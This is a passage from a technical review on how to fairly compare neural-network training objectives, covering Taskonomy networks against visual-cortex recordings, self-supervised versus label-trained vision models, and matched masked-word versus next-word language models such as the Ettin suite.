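In *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*, Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2021) used 18 of the same networks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about V4. They analysed brain scans of 16 people who had looked at 50 pictures of indoor scenes. For each network, they used the RSA tables from the last two encoder layers to predict the RSA table for each brain region.

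The broad pattern was plausible. Networks trained on 2D tasks fitted early visual areas best, those trained on 3D tasks fitted areas towards the top of the brain, and those trained on semantic tasks fitted areas further along the lower surface. But in human V4, the edge-detection network uniquely explained more variance than any other leading network did. In the macaque study, a network trained on the same task had predicted V4 no better than an untrained network.

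Dwivedi and colleagues also say that the networks differ only in their task, and the objections about decoders and labels apply to their study as well. But these can't explain the disagreement, because both studies use the same family of networks. The cause must lie in the brains, the pictures or the analysis. An earlier study by Wang, Tarr and Wehbe (2019), *Neural Taskonomy*, helps to narrow it down:

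| | Cadena and colleagues | Dwivedi and colleagues | *Neural Taskonomy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | macaque neurons | human brain scans | human brain scans |
| Pictures | thousands from ImageNet | 50 indoor scenes | about 5,000 natural images |
| Layers | best of five | last two of the encoder | final layer |
| Score | fitted prediction | RSA with regression | fitted prediction |
| Best tasks | scene and object classification (V4) | edge detection (V4) | scene and object classification (all regions tested) |

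The choice of layers probably contributes. Dwivedi and colleagues chose the last two layers because the networks differ most there. But in the macaque study, the classification networks predicted V4 best from an earlier layer, which the human study did not test. By the last layers, a classifier may have discarded visual detail that V4 still represents, while an edge detector has to keep it. The edge detector could then predict V4 better even if a classifier's middle layers resembled V4 more closely.

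But layers can't be the only reason, since *Neural Taskonomy* also used late layers and still found that classification did best. It combined the early visual areas into one region, so it has no separate result for V4. Cadena and colleagues suggest that brain scans average away the complex responses of individual neurons. That can't be the whole explanation either, because *Neural Taskonomy* also used brain scans.

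The two studies that favour classification both use large, varied sets of pictures and fitted predictions. The 50 rooms give a region little variety of objects to distinguish, so differences in edges and layout may dominate the RSA table. RSA is also more sensitive than a fitted readout to how strongly a network represents each feature. Applying both measures to the same recordings would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

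The result for human V4 is also one of the less secure in the study. The three best networks together explained more than 60 per cent of the explainable variance in nine of the 15 regions tested, but V4 was not among the nine. The ranking by unique variance has a further weakness. A network's unique variance is

R²(all three networks) − R²(the other two),

so a network gets little credit if one of the others is similar to it, however well it fits the brain. Dwivedi and colleagues warn about this where two of the three leading networks come from the same group.

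The same 18 networks may be more informative about timing. *Visual features are processed before navigational affordances in the human brain* (Dwivedi, Sadiya and colleagues, 2024) compared them with electrical activity recorded from the scalps of 16 people who viewed the same 50 scenes. The unique contribution of the 2D networks peaked 128 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and that of the semantic networks peaked at 162 milliseconds. The same networks are compared with the recordings at every time point, so an advantage from outside labels could raise the semantic networks' contribution but would not obviously delay its peak. The labels still affect what "semantic" means here, because the networks' categories came from ImageNet, Places and COCO.

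### Computer-generated objects

Synthetic images don't need labels from a network trained on other photographs. For *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) created pictures of objects with a 3D graphics program, which sets each object's category, position and pose and so can label all three exactly. They then trained convolutional networks on the same images to estimate different combinations of these properties, and repeated the training from several seeds.

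Networks that learned only a few spatial properties matched recordings from the ventral visual stream, which includes V4, about as well as networks that learned hundreds of categories. The two kinds of network also had very similar representations, especially in their early and middle layers. The advantage of training on categories largely disappeared when the labels for both kinds of task came from a single source and both tasks required short answers.

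Xie and colleagues attribute part of this similarity to variation in the images that the networks were not trained to report. A network trained only to recognise objects must recognise a chair at many angles and distances, and it may learn to represent those changes too. Likewise, a network trained to estimate pose must do so for many different shapes. Two objectives can produce similar representations because the images contain the same kinds of variation.

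This doesn't overturn the macaque result. The spatial tasks here concern an object's position and pose, whereas Taskonomy's tasks with short spatial answers mostly concern the camera or the room. The images and brain recordings also differ. But the study makes it harder to argue from Taskonomy that the ventral stream must be built for categories. In the study, networks that estimated spatial properties more accurately also tended to match the brain better, which is a reason to retrain Taskonomy's weakest networks, such as those for camera movement, before ruling out their tasks as a function of V4.

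## Category labels versus self-supervision on ImageNet

Taskonomy has no contrastive network, so it can't show whether contrastive learning could replace category labels. ImageNet suits the question better because researchers can train one network with its labels and another without them on the same photographs.

Some neuroscientists believe that the ventral visual stream develops as it does because the brain needs to sort things into categories. As evidence, they have sometimes cited the ability of networks trained to name categories to predict the stream's activity. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, object that ImageNet's categories, which include 90 breeds of dog, are much finer than the categories in these theories, such as faces, bodies and scenes. They trained networks without labels to see whether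 categories, and a match to the brain, would appear anyway.

### Telling photographs apart

Their objective, instance-prototype contrastive learning, starts with five altered copies of each photograph. An AlexNet, slightly modified to stabilize training, turns each copy into a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. The average of the five vectors is the photograph's prototype. Training moves each copy's vector towards the prototype and away from the stored vectors of the 4,096 most recent images. In the earlier contrastive formula, the prototype roughly takes the place of z⁺, and the stored vectors serve as the wrong answers.

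This loss doesn't reward placing photographs of beagles close together, because it treats a second photograph of a beagle as a wrong answer, just like a photograph of a bridge. Konkle and Alvarez expected categories to emerge because members of a category tend to look alike, so a network that arranges photographs by visual features will place many of them close together.

The label-trained network used the same modified AlexNet, photographs, batch size and learning-rate settings as the self-supervised network, and it also received five altered copies of each photograph. It had 1,000 outputs, one per category, and no final scaling step. A second label-trained network received one copy of each photograph, as is more usual.

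To measure category structure, the researchers predicted each test photograph's category by a vote among its 200 nearest neighbours. Five self-supervised networks, trained with slightly different settings, averaged 37.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 3.5 per cent for untrained networks and 0.1 per cent for guessing. The label-trained counterpart reached 58.8 per cent, and the one-copy version 55.5 per cent. A network can therefore represent categories to a considerable degree without labels, although labels added about 21 percentage points of accuracy.

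### Two sets of test pictures

The brain comparison used two sets of scans. In one, seven people looked at 40 pictures, which showed eight items, some animate and some inanimate, from five angles each. In the other, ten people looked at 72 everyday inanimate objects. Konkle and Alvarez divided the ventral stream into early visual cortex (V1 to V3) and the posterior and anterior parts of the object-responsive cortex beyond it.

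Their score combines linear predictivity with RSA. For each voxel, they fitted a ridge regression on all the pictures but one and predicted the response to the picture left out. They then made a table of dissimilarities from the predicted responses and correlated it with the table from the measured responses. They chose the best layer on half of the participants and scored it on the other half. These are the percentages of explainable variance that each kind of network accounted for:

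| Test pictures | Brain region | Self-supervised | Label-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight items at five angles | Early | 88 | 82 |
| Eight items at five angles | Posterior | 84 | 91 |
| Eight items at five angles | Anterior | 94 | 87 |
| 72 inanimate objects | Early | 74 | 65 |
| 72 inanimate objects | Posterior | 47 | 41 |
| 72 inanimate objects | Anterior | 32 | 28 |

The label-trained network did significantly better than the self-supervised one in 4 of 60 statistical comparisons, and in none after correction for the number of comparisons. This is good evidence that labels are unnecessary for a match of this quality, but weaker evidence that the two objectives are equal, because seven or ten participants may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

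The early and posterior regions are also a poor test of the training objective, because untrained networks were competitive with trained ones in early visual cortex and partly so in the posterior region. Both kinds of trained network clearly beat the untrained network only in the anterior region, where the self-supervised networks had slightly higher averages on both sets of pictures.

The results depend on the test pictures in two ways. In the anterior region, networks trained with either objective capture nearly everything there is to explain on the first set but miss about 70 per cent of it on the second. In the posterior region, the label-trained network leads by 7 points on the first set but trails by 6 on the second. The first set has only eight different items, so broad differences, such as animate versus inanimate, may account for much of its dissimilarity table. The second set has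 no animals, and a network must capture finer differences to do well.

Newer self-supervised networks did not close the gap on the 72 objects. Konkle and Alvarez tested SimCLR, MoCo v2 and SwAV in a mixed collection of networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 26 to 73 per cent, and found that the more accurate networks did not match the brain any better. They also cite work on macaques by Zhuang and colleagues (2021), who found that contrastive networks matched label-trained ones but that several other label-free objectives, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next video frame, did worse. The parity therefore holds for contrastive learning but not for self-supervision in general.

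The result also depends on the score. With ordinary RSA, which fits no weights, the label-trained network matched the anterior region better on the rotated items. Konkle and Alvarez suggest that their self-supervised networks lacked training with rotation, since none of the five copies of each image was rotated. The label-trained counterpart had no rotated copies either, so the difference must come from how the two objectives use the training images. ImageNet photographs show members of a category from many angles, and a shared label rewards a network for treating them alike. The self-supervised loss rewards tolerance only to the changes the program makes when it creates the copies.

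### Retraining on faces, places and other objects

Konkle and Alvarez next kept the self-supervised objective and varied the photographs. They trained six more networks: a new baseline on ImageNet, one on a different collection of objects, one on places, one on faces, and two on mixtures of objects, places and faces. One mixture supplied as many images per pass as ImageNet, and the other supplied nearly three times as many.

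The training images made little difference on average, with the correlation with the brain differing from the baseline's by less than 0.044. The exception was the network trained only on faces, which did much worse on the rotated items in the posterior and anterior regions. On the 72 inanimate objects, however, it matched the anterior region about as well as the ImageNet network did. A researcher who had used only those objects might have concluded that a network can learn about objects as well from faces as from ImageNet.

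The face network also needed a lower learning rate to train stably, so it differs from the others in more than its images. None of the six networks was trained with labels, so the experiment varies D for only one value of O and can't show whether labels would matter more with other photographs.

### Distortions are part of the objective

Cropping and recolouring are usually part of the training recipe, but in contrastive learning they also determine which differences between images the network should ignore. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the paper that introduced SimCLR, put it in a heading: "Data augmentation defines predictive tasks." (Augmentation is the technical term for these distortions.)

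"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" reports that cropping alone leaves a shortcut. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by comparing colour histograms and learn little about shape. Randomly changing the colours of each crop removes this shortcut.

*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains mathematically how distortions can also bring images of the same category closer together. Whole photographs of two different dogs may be far apart, but small crops of their fur can be close. In the paper's simplified model, adding random changes in brightness halves the smallest distance between different images of the same class, if each crop contains only one kind of thing. The paper cites SimCLR results of 56.3 per cent accuracy with cropping and colour changes together,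 against 18.8 per cent with colour changes alone.

This creates a problem for matching. If the two networks receive different distortions, the distortions are a confound. If they receive the same ones, the choice may favour one side. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with both objectives on ImageNet and varied the strength of the colour changes. SimCLR's accuracy is that of a linear classifier trained on its fixed features:

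| Distortions | SimCLR | Label-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest colour changes | 59.6 | 77.0 | 17.4 |
| Strongest colour changes, plus blur | 64.5 | 75.4 | 10.9 |
| Best for each objective | 64.5 | 77.1 | 12.6 |

The first two rows are both matched comparisons, but they give quite different estimates of the objective's effect. The third compares each objective at its best, but no longer holds the distortions fixed. None of the three gives the correct gap in general because each addresses a different question, so researchers have to specify which one they asked.

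Konkle and Alvarez made a matched comparison. Their five main self-supervised networks and the label-trained counterpart all received random crops, horizontal flips, conversion to greyscale, and changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A second label-trained network received one altered copy of each image instead of five. The six networks in the retraining experiment, including the new ImageNet baseline, received milder crops so that close-up faces would stay recognisable. The one-copy control shows that using five copies did not lower the classifier's accuracy. It did not test the strength of the distortions, so a classifier trained with gentler colour changes might still have matched the brain better or worse.

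Some properties of a network depend more on the distortions than on the objective. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) measured shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the percentage of pictures a network classifies by shape, among those it classifies by either the right shape or the right texture. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels scored 19.5 per cent. With the same objective, adding colour changes raised the score to 25.8 per cent, and adding blur, noise, gentler crops, more frequent distortions and longer training raised it step by step to 62.2 per cent.

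SimCLR normally trains with colour changes and blur, so comparing it with an ordinary classifier would wrongly attribute some of the increase in shape bias from these distortions to SimCLR's objective. Hermann and colleagues avoided this mistake by also training a classifier with SimCLR's distortions. They concluded that objectives have small but significant effects on shape bias, and that distortions have much larger effects.

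SimCLR-like networks differ from classifiers in the form of the loss as well as in the use of labels, which is another confound in comparing them. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) describes a network that has a contrastive loss but also uses labels, so that copies of any image in the same category count as right answers. On ImageNet, it was more accurate than an ordinary classifier at every strength of distortion tested, with both ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-200. Adding such a network to the study by Konkle and Alvarez would show whether labels affect the match to the brain when both networks have a contrastive loss.

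### Where in the network the objective matters

Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, made layer-by-layer comparisons of networks trained with different objectives. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021), Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s with SimCLR and three with labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and compared them using linear CKA.

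A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each of which computes a correction, adds it to its input and passes on the sum. The sums were similar across the two objectives through most of the network, but the corrections differed beyond the first layers, so the networks arrived at similar representations by different steps. In the last three blocks, the sums also diverged rapidly.

To study the last blocks, Grigg and colleagues made two randomly distorted versions of every test picture and compared the networks' responses to them. In SimCLR, the two responses became more alike with depth, especially near the end, as its loss requires. The label-trained networks showed no such steady increase, even though they were tested with the milder distortions used in their own training. Their last blocks moved towards a representation in which each category has its own direction. SimCLR also moved closer to this kind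 of representation with depth, but much more slowly at the end.

The study matched the architecture and images but not the training procedure. The SimCLR networks were trained for 1,300 passes through the data with strong distortions, and the label-trained networks for 300 with only random crops and flips. These differences could account for some of the divergence in the late layers. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the late layers of another through a small trained connection, and checked whether the combination still classified well. SimCLR and label-trained networks were equivalent by this test, but their CKA similarity was lower than that of two label-trained networks with different starting weights. The trained connection can undo differences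 in geometry that CKA detects.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) made a narrower comparison in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They kept ImageNet's photographs and labels and changed only the loss function, the formula that penalises wrong answers. They trained eight ResNet-50s with each of nine losses, tuning the settings separately for each loss. Measured with CKA, the networks' representations differed consistently between losses only from about the thirteenth block onwards.

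Those late differences were large. To measure them, Kornblith and colleagues used the distances between photographs in the last layer before the output:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a category / average distance overall).

A value near 1 means that photographs of the same category have almost identical representations. Four of the nine losses show the range. The last two columns give accuracy at identifying kinds of car with a linear classifier on the fixed features, and average accuracy over eight new tasks when the whole network trains further:

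| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, fixed features | New tasks, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the standard loss) | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 86.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

The networks score within a point of each other on ImageNet, but their fixed features differ fourfold in how useful they are for recognising cars. Further training nearly removes this difference because it changes the late layers most. Changing even one constant in a single loss can have a large effect, as when raising the temperature of the cosine softmax from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.236 to 0.770.

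The last layer of a network trained with labels therefore depends on the classification loss, so a study that compares it with the last layer of a self-supervised network could get a different answer with another loss. A study that picks the best layer for each brain region, as Konkle and Alvarez did, will tend to find little effect of the training objective in regions that an early or middle layer fits best.

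Self-supervised networks may differ less from each other. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) reports that CKA between networks trained with different self-supervised objectives was about as high as between repeated runs with the same objective. Gwilliam and Shrivastava had earlier found low CKA between such methods. Tuning is one possible reason for the disagreement, since the 2022 paper reports that a tuned SimCLR performed much better than the original version.

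### Which measures separate the objectives?

A recent study of 35 ImageNet-1k models by Wu and colleagues tests how far these conclusions depend on the measure. RSA and linear CKA separated families of models best, with the d′ values of just over 3.9 given earlier. A measure that allows only a rotation between two representations scored 2.96. Linear predictivity, which allows any linear map, scored 2.09, and a measure based on canonical correlations scored 1.02. In general, the more freely a measure can transform one representation to fit another, the less well it separates families of models. This may partly explain why Konkle and Alvarez found parity with fitted weights and an exception without them.

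These d′ values are averages over families of networks that differ in architecture, objective or both, so they don't isolate the effect of the objective. The label-trained convolutional family has 14 networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, while the self-supervised family has four, all ResNet-50s.

Wu and colleagues also combined the measures into one that strengthens the similarities on which the individual measures agree. With this combined measure, self-supervised ResNets grouped more closely with self-supervised transformers than with label-trained ResNets, so the objective mattered more than the architecture. But the main analysis used the layer just before the output, where the earlier studies found that objectives matter most. Architecture might well matter more in the middle layers.

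Training without labels may not be what makes the self-supervised models group together. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image instead of matching altered copies of it, grouped with two label-trained families, ConvNeXt and Swin. The self-supervised clusters also changed when Wu and colleagues tested the models on CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet images, while the label-trained clusters stayed the same.

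### From seed to dataset: which differences change errors?

How large is the effect of the objective beside other differences? Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared networks by their mistakes. They took a label-trained ResNet-50 as a base and paired it with other networks, and counted the ImageNet test images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. The main analysis used only networks with 74 to 78 per cent accuracy, so that a difference in skill would not pass for a difference in kind. Their appendix gives the figure for each network:

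| Main difference from the base network | Images only one network gets right |
|---|---|
| Seed | 8.5% |
| Training settings | 8.5 to 11.3% |
| Architecture (17 networks) | 10.3 to 14.7% |
| Objective (2 networks) | 12.5 and 12.8% |
| Training data (4 networks) | 12.5 to 23.0% |

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues rank the differences in this order, from seed to dataset. The ends of the ranking are clear, but the objective's place in it is not. The two networks trained with a different objective fall within the range for architecture, and their average is only about one percentage point above the architecture average. One is a small transformer trained on another network's outputs, so its architecture differs too. The other, SimCLR, was trained further with labels before the test.

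The categories are also nested. When the researchers change the objective, they also change the settings and architecture to suit it, and when they change the dataset, they change whatever else gives the best performance. CLIP and ALIGN, at the top of the last row, learned from captions as well as from different images. The same row includes a transformer trained with labels on ImageNet-21k, whose difference from the base network, 12.5 per cent, is slightly smaller than SimCLR's.

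The ranking also depends on what a study counts as an objective and what it counts as a setting. Label smoothing trains the network to leave a little probability for wrong categories. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues count it as a training setting, but Kornblith and colleagues count it as one of their nine losses. If label smoothing moved to the row for objectives, that row would start at 8.8 per cent.

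The way a network gives its answers also affects the figure. ALIGN had the highest, 23.0 per cent, when it chose among category names without further training. The figure fell to 16.8 per cent with a linear classifier trained on features from the same image encoder. Part of the fall comes from higher accuracy, which leaves fewer mistakes on which networks can differ.

Networks ranked by how similar their errors are may fall in a different order when ranked by how similar their representations are. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the base ResNet-50 with six other networks, including SimCLR, CLIP and a second ResNet-50, linear CKA was poorly correlated with how often both networks were right or both were wrong.

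## Masked-word versus next-word prediction: paired language models

Language models pose the same matching problem as vision models, and masked-word and next-word prediction add another difficulty because they need different access to the text. Comparisons of the two objectives have often used BERT and GPT-2, which are free to download and come in similar sizes. But Google trained BERT on books and Wikipedia, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models' tokenizers also split the same sentence differently, and BERT was trained on a second task, judging whether one passage follows another. Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* that such models also differ in computation and training settings.

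Collecting more public models doesn't solve the problem, because the objective and the scale of training vary together, as with CLIP and captions. Some of the best models for representing text began as next-word models, but Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, point out that these are much larger than typical masked-word models and learned from far more text.

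### Six pairs from one recipe

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built a suite called Ettin to compare masked-word and next-word models. It has one model of each kind at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same layers, tokenizer, training data, learning rate and batch size. The five smaller pairs trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The largest pair trained on only a third as many because the researchers lacked computing time.

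The models in a pair differ by design in their objective and in the direction of their attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The masked-word model has two-way attention, so a token can use words before and after it, while the next-word model has one-way attention, so a token can use only earlier words.

The recipe was adapted from ModernBERT, a masked-word model, so it might have suited that objective better. To check, Weller and colleagues compared their models with others of similar size. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, their 150-million-parameter masked-word model averaged 88.9, against 88.4 for ModernBERT. Their largest next-word model averaged 59.0 on ten other tasks, against 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The recipe therefore works well for both objectives, though it may still suit one better than the other.

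The main comparison used three measures. Classification is accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Retrieval scores how well a model ranks passages for a search query. Generation is the average over the ten tasks, which cover commonsense, factual knowledge and completing a text. In each cell, the masked-word model's score comes first:

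| Parameters | Classification | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 / 77.6 | 30.9 / 29.1 | 35.1 / 36.4 |
| 32 million | 83.4 / 80.4 | 35.1 / 32.9 | 36.6 / 38.7 |
| 68 million | 87.0 / 83.9 | 38.2 / 36.1 | 39.1 / 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 / 85.6 | 40.0 / 37.7 | 42.9 / 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 / 88.2 | 42.2 / 39.9 | 48.2 / 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 / 89.9 | 43.4 / 41.7 | 50.7 / 59.0 |

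The masked-word model was better at classification and retrieval at every size, and the next-word model was better at generation. The type of model can matter more than a large difference in size. For instance, the 150-million-parameter masked-word model classified better than the 400-million-parameter next-word model when both had trained on the full 2 trillion tokens.

The next-word models' lead in generation grew from 1.3 points in the smallest pair to 4.9 in the 400-million-parameter pair and 8.3 in the largest. The last increase can't be attributed to size alone, because the largest pair was also trained on less text. The comparison within that pair is still matched.

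The generation scores depend partly on how the researchers generated text with the masked-word models. They put three mask tokens at the end of the text, had the model fill in the first, and repeated the process for each new word. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this method could be improved, and they had to adjust it for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, the next-word model scored 29.3 on TriviaQA and the masked-word model scored 7.6. This difference accounts for about a quarter of the 8.3-point gap. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the masked-word model scored higher at every size up to 400 million parameters.

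### Predicting pronouns

Weller and colleagues also used the suite to study gender bias. They recorded which pronoun each model preferred in sentences about people in various occupations. The stereotypical pronoun was male in half of the sentences and female in the other half. Both kinds of model favoured male pronouns, but the masked-word models chose gender-neutral ones more often. Larger next-word models chose male pronouns less often than smaller ones, but the trend with size was less regular for the masked-word models.

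The models in each pair were trained on the same text, so a difference in training data can't explain the result. Weller and colleagues attribute it to the masked-word objective, but the two kinds of model were also tested differently. The masked-word models filled in a blank, while the next-word models gave a probability to each version of the whole sentence. These procedures might favour different pronouns even if the models had learned the same associations.

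### Attention direction and scored tokens

Ordinary next-word prediction requires one-way attention, at least over the words to be predicted, because with two-way attention the model could copy each answer from its input. Masked-word prediction works with either kind, since the answer is missing from the input. This leaves three usable combinations of objective and attention. Ettin compares two of them, next-word prediction with one-way attention and masked-word prediction with two-way attention, so its results measure the combined effect of changing both objective and attention.

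The number of scored tokens also changes with the objective. A next-word model gets a training signal from nearly every token it reads, but a masked-word model gets one only from the hidden tokens. Ettin's masked-word models had 30 per cent of tokens hidden for the first 1.95 trillion and 15 per cent for the last 50 billion, so the number scored was

0.30 × 1,950 billion + 0.15 × 50 billion = 592.5 billion.

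Training scored the next-word models' predictions on nearly 2 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as for the masked-word models. The masked-word models also trained on text with up to 30 per cent of the tokens missing, while the next-word models read intact text.

Researchers could remove the difference in scored tokens by training another next-word model that reads every token but is scored on a random 30 per cent of positions. The masked-word and next-word models would still differ in attention. If the new model's classification score stayed the same, the number of scored tokens would not explain the gap.

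### Crossing attention with the objective

Artetxe and colleagues trained the missing combination, masked-word prediction with one-way attention. They moved the slots for the masked words to the end of the document but kept the slots' original position labels. A one-way model therefore reads all the remaining text, including the words that originally came after a gap, before it predicts the masked words. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens and used the same settings for all models of a given size.

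One test removed a word from each document and had the models choose among 32 candidates. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Objective and attention | 125 million parameters | 355 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word, one-way | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| Masked-word, one-way | 69.7 | 73.4 |
| Masked-word, two-way | 71.0 | 75.0 |

With one-way attention, changing the objective made at most 0.3 points' difference. Changing the attention while keeping masked-word prediction added about 1.4 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger. Comparing only the first and last rows would have made the objective seem responsible for a gain that came mostly from attention. But the test may slightly favour the last row, because the candidates came from a small two-way masked-word model.

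Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, varied both architecture and training objective in much larger models. The first architecture used one-way attention throughout. The second used two-way attention for the text it was given and one-way attention for the text it wrote. The third, an encoder-decoder, did the same but had separate layers for reading and writing. They trained each architecture once with masked-word prediction and once with a form of next-word prediction, for six models in all, each trained on 168 billion tokens.

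The one-way next-word model was scored on all of those tokens. The other two next-word models took the text up to a random point as input and were scored only on what followed, about half the tokens. The masked-word models were scored on about 18 per cent, or 30 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues treat these differences as part of the objectives.

Right after this training, they tested only the next-word models, because the masked-word models could not yet follow a written prompt properly. On the larger set of tasks, the one-way model did best with 44.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.5 for the partly two-way model, 39.9 for the encoder-decoder and 32.9 for guessing.

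The researchers then trained all six models further on many tasks written as prompts, which changed the ranking. The masked-word encoder-decoder now did best, and the partly two-way masked-word model came a close second on the larger set. But the one-way masked-word model was one of the two worst. On that set, masked-word prediction gave better results than next-word prediction for the architectures with some two-way attention, but worse results for the one-way architecture. Because of this interaction, the objective's average effect across the three architectures would not describe any of them well.

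### What "equal" can mean

Two language models can be equal in one respect only by being unequal in another. The main options are:

| What the models share | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Tokens read | The number of tokens scored |
| Tokens scored | The amount of text read |
| Computation | The number of parameters |
| Pretraining loss | The length of training |
| Settings | How well the settings suit each objective |
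| Tuning effort | The settings themselves |

Wang and colleagues approximately matched the computation each architecture used. An encoder-decoder uses only some of its layers for each token, so they gave theirs 11 billion parameters and the other architectures 4.8 billion.

Equal tokens and computation don't guarantee that both models have finished learning. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared next-word prediction with masked diffusion, a relative of masked-word prediction that generates text by filling in hidden words over several steps. Both models trained for 20,000 steps on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, going through the collection more than six times. By step 14,000, the next-word model had begun to overfit, meaning that its predictions on new text were getting worse as it fit the training stories more closely. The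 diffusion model was still improving at the end. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) suggests a reason repetition might affect them differently: diffusion hides different words on each pass, so the same text provides new prediction problems.

Models can also be matched by loss. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared architectures this way in *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* They made one type of layer eight times wider than usual, and compared the wide and ordinary models when both predicted words equally well on text like their training data. The wide models did worse on most other tasks. Lu and colleagues argue that if two architectures reach the same loss on the same data, any remaining difference in ability probably comes from the architecture.

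Their method requires both models to have the same objective, so it doesn't directly apply here. In "She poured the tea into a ___ and drank it", a masked-word model can use "drank it" to predict "cup", but a next-word model cannot. The masked-word model may therefore have a lower loss on this word without knowing more about tea or cups. Even the losses of two masked-word models aren't comparable if one has 15 per cent of its words hidden and the other 40 per cent.

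The two models in each Ettin pair share the same settings, which may suit one objective better than the other. The alternative is to tune each model separately, as *Physics of Language Models*, a study of 64 language models, did when comparing architectures. It searched a wide range of learning rates for each configuration, then ran full training at the best two or three. Its baseline 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia had trained on the same data and budget, which the paper attributes to tuning. The architectural change it tested, a set of small layers that mix neighbouring tokens, added only 0.8 to 1.5 points to the average over 13 benchmarks. Leaving the baseline untuned could therefore have affected the scores more than the architectural change did.

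The conclusion also held across the learning rates tested. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with the extra layers beat the best run without them on the benchmark average. Ettin used one learning rate at each size, so its results can't be checked this way.

Tuning a masked-word model also involves choosing what percentage of words to hide. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent and found that the best choice depended on the model's size and the task. Next-word prediction has no equivalent setting. If both objectives got the same number of tuning runs, each masking percentage would therefore get fewer runs than next-word prediction.

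### Switching objectives

Since next-word models are more common, it would be useful to know whether further training can turn one into a good masked-word model. Weller and colleagues tried this in both directions by changing each finished model's objective and attention and training it on 50 billion more tokens (about a third of that for the largest pair). In the converted next-word models, the vector of the preceding token predicts each hidden word, so this stage differs slightly from ordinary masked-word training. The results at 400 million parameters were:

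| Training | Classification | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word only | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Next-word, then masked-word | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Next-word only | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Masked-word, then next-word | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

Converting the next-word model closed about two-thirds of the retrieval gap, and more than nine-tenths in the largest pair, where it did not improve classification. Converting the masked-word model closed less than a fifth of the generation gap. The masked-word model also lost its advantage on a harder test of whom a pronoun refers to, as its score fell from 70.3 per cent to 54.0, where guessing gives 50.

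Weller and colleagues conclude that further training does not make up for starting with the wrong objective. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found results more favourable to switching objectives. They trained masked-word and next-word models on the same 100 billion tokens, in the same order, and then trained both with masked-word prediction for up to 22,000 more steps, or about 52 billion tokens. The models that started with next-word prediction did better on sentence classification and on labelling individual words, and about equally well on retrieval and question answering.

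The second stage was about the same length in both studies, but it followed very different amounts of training. One study trained on 52 billion tokens after a first stage of 100 billion, about half the first stage's length, while the other trained on 50 billion after 2 trillion, or 2.5 per cent. The shorter first stage may also have favoured next-word prediction. In the smaller study, next-word models led on sentence classification and question answering for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps, before masked-word models caught up and generally overtook them. Weller and colleagues suggest that next-word models have this early advantage because they learn from every token.

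Researchers could test this with the copies of each Ettin model that Weller and colleagues saved every 8.5 billion tokens. They could convert a copy saved after about 100 billion tokens and compare it with a masked-word model trained on the same total number of tokens. If conversion worked much better from the early copy than from the finished model, the length of the first stage would explain much of the disagreement.

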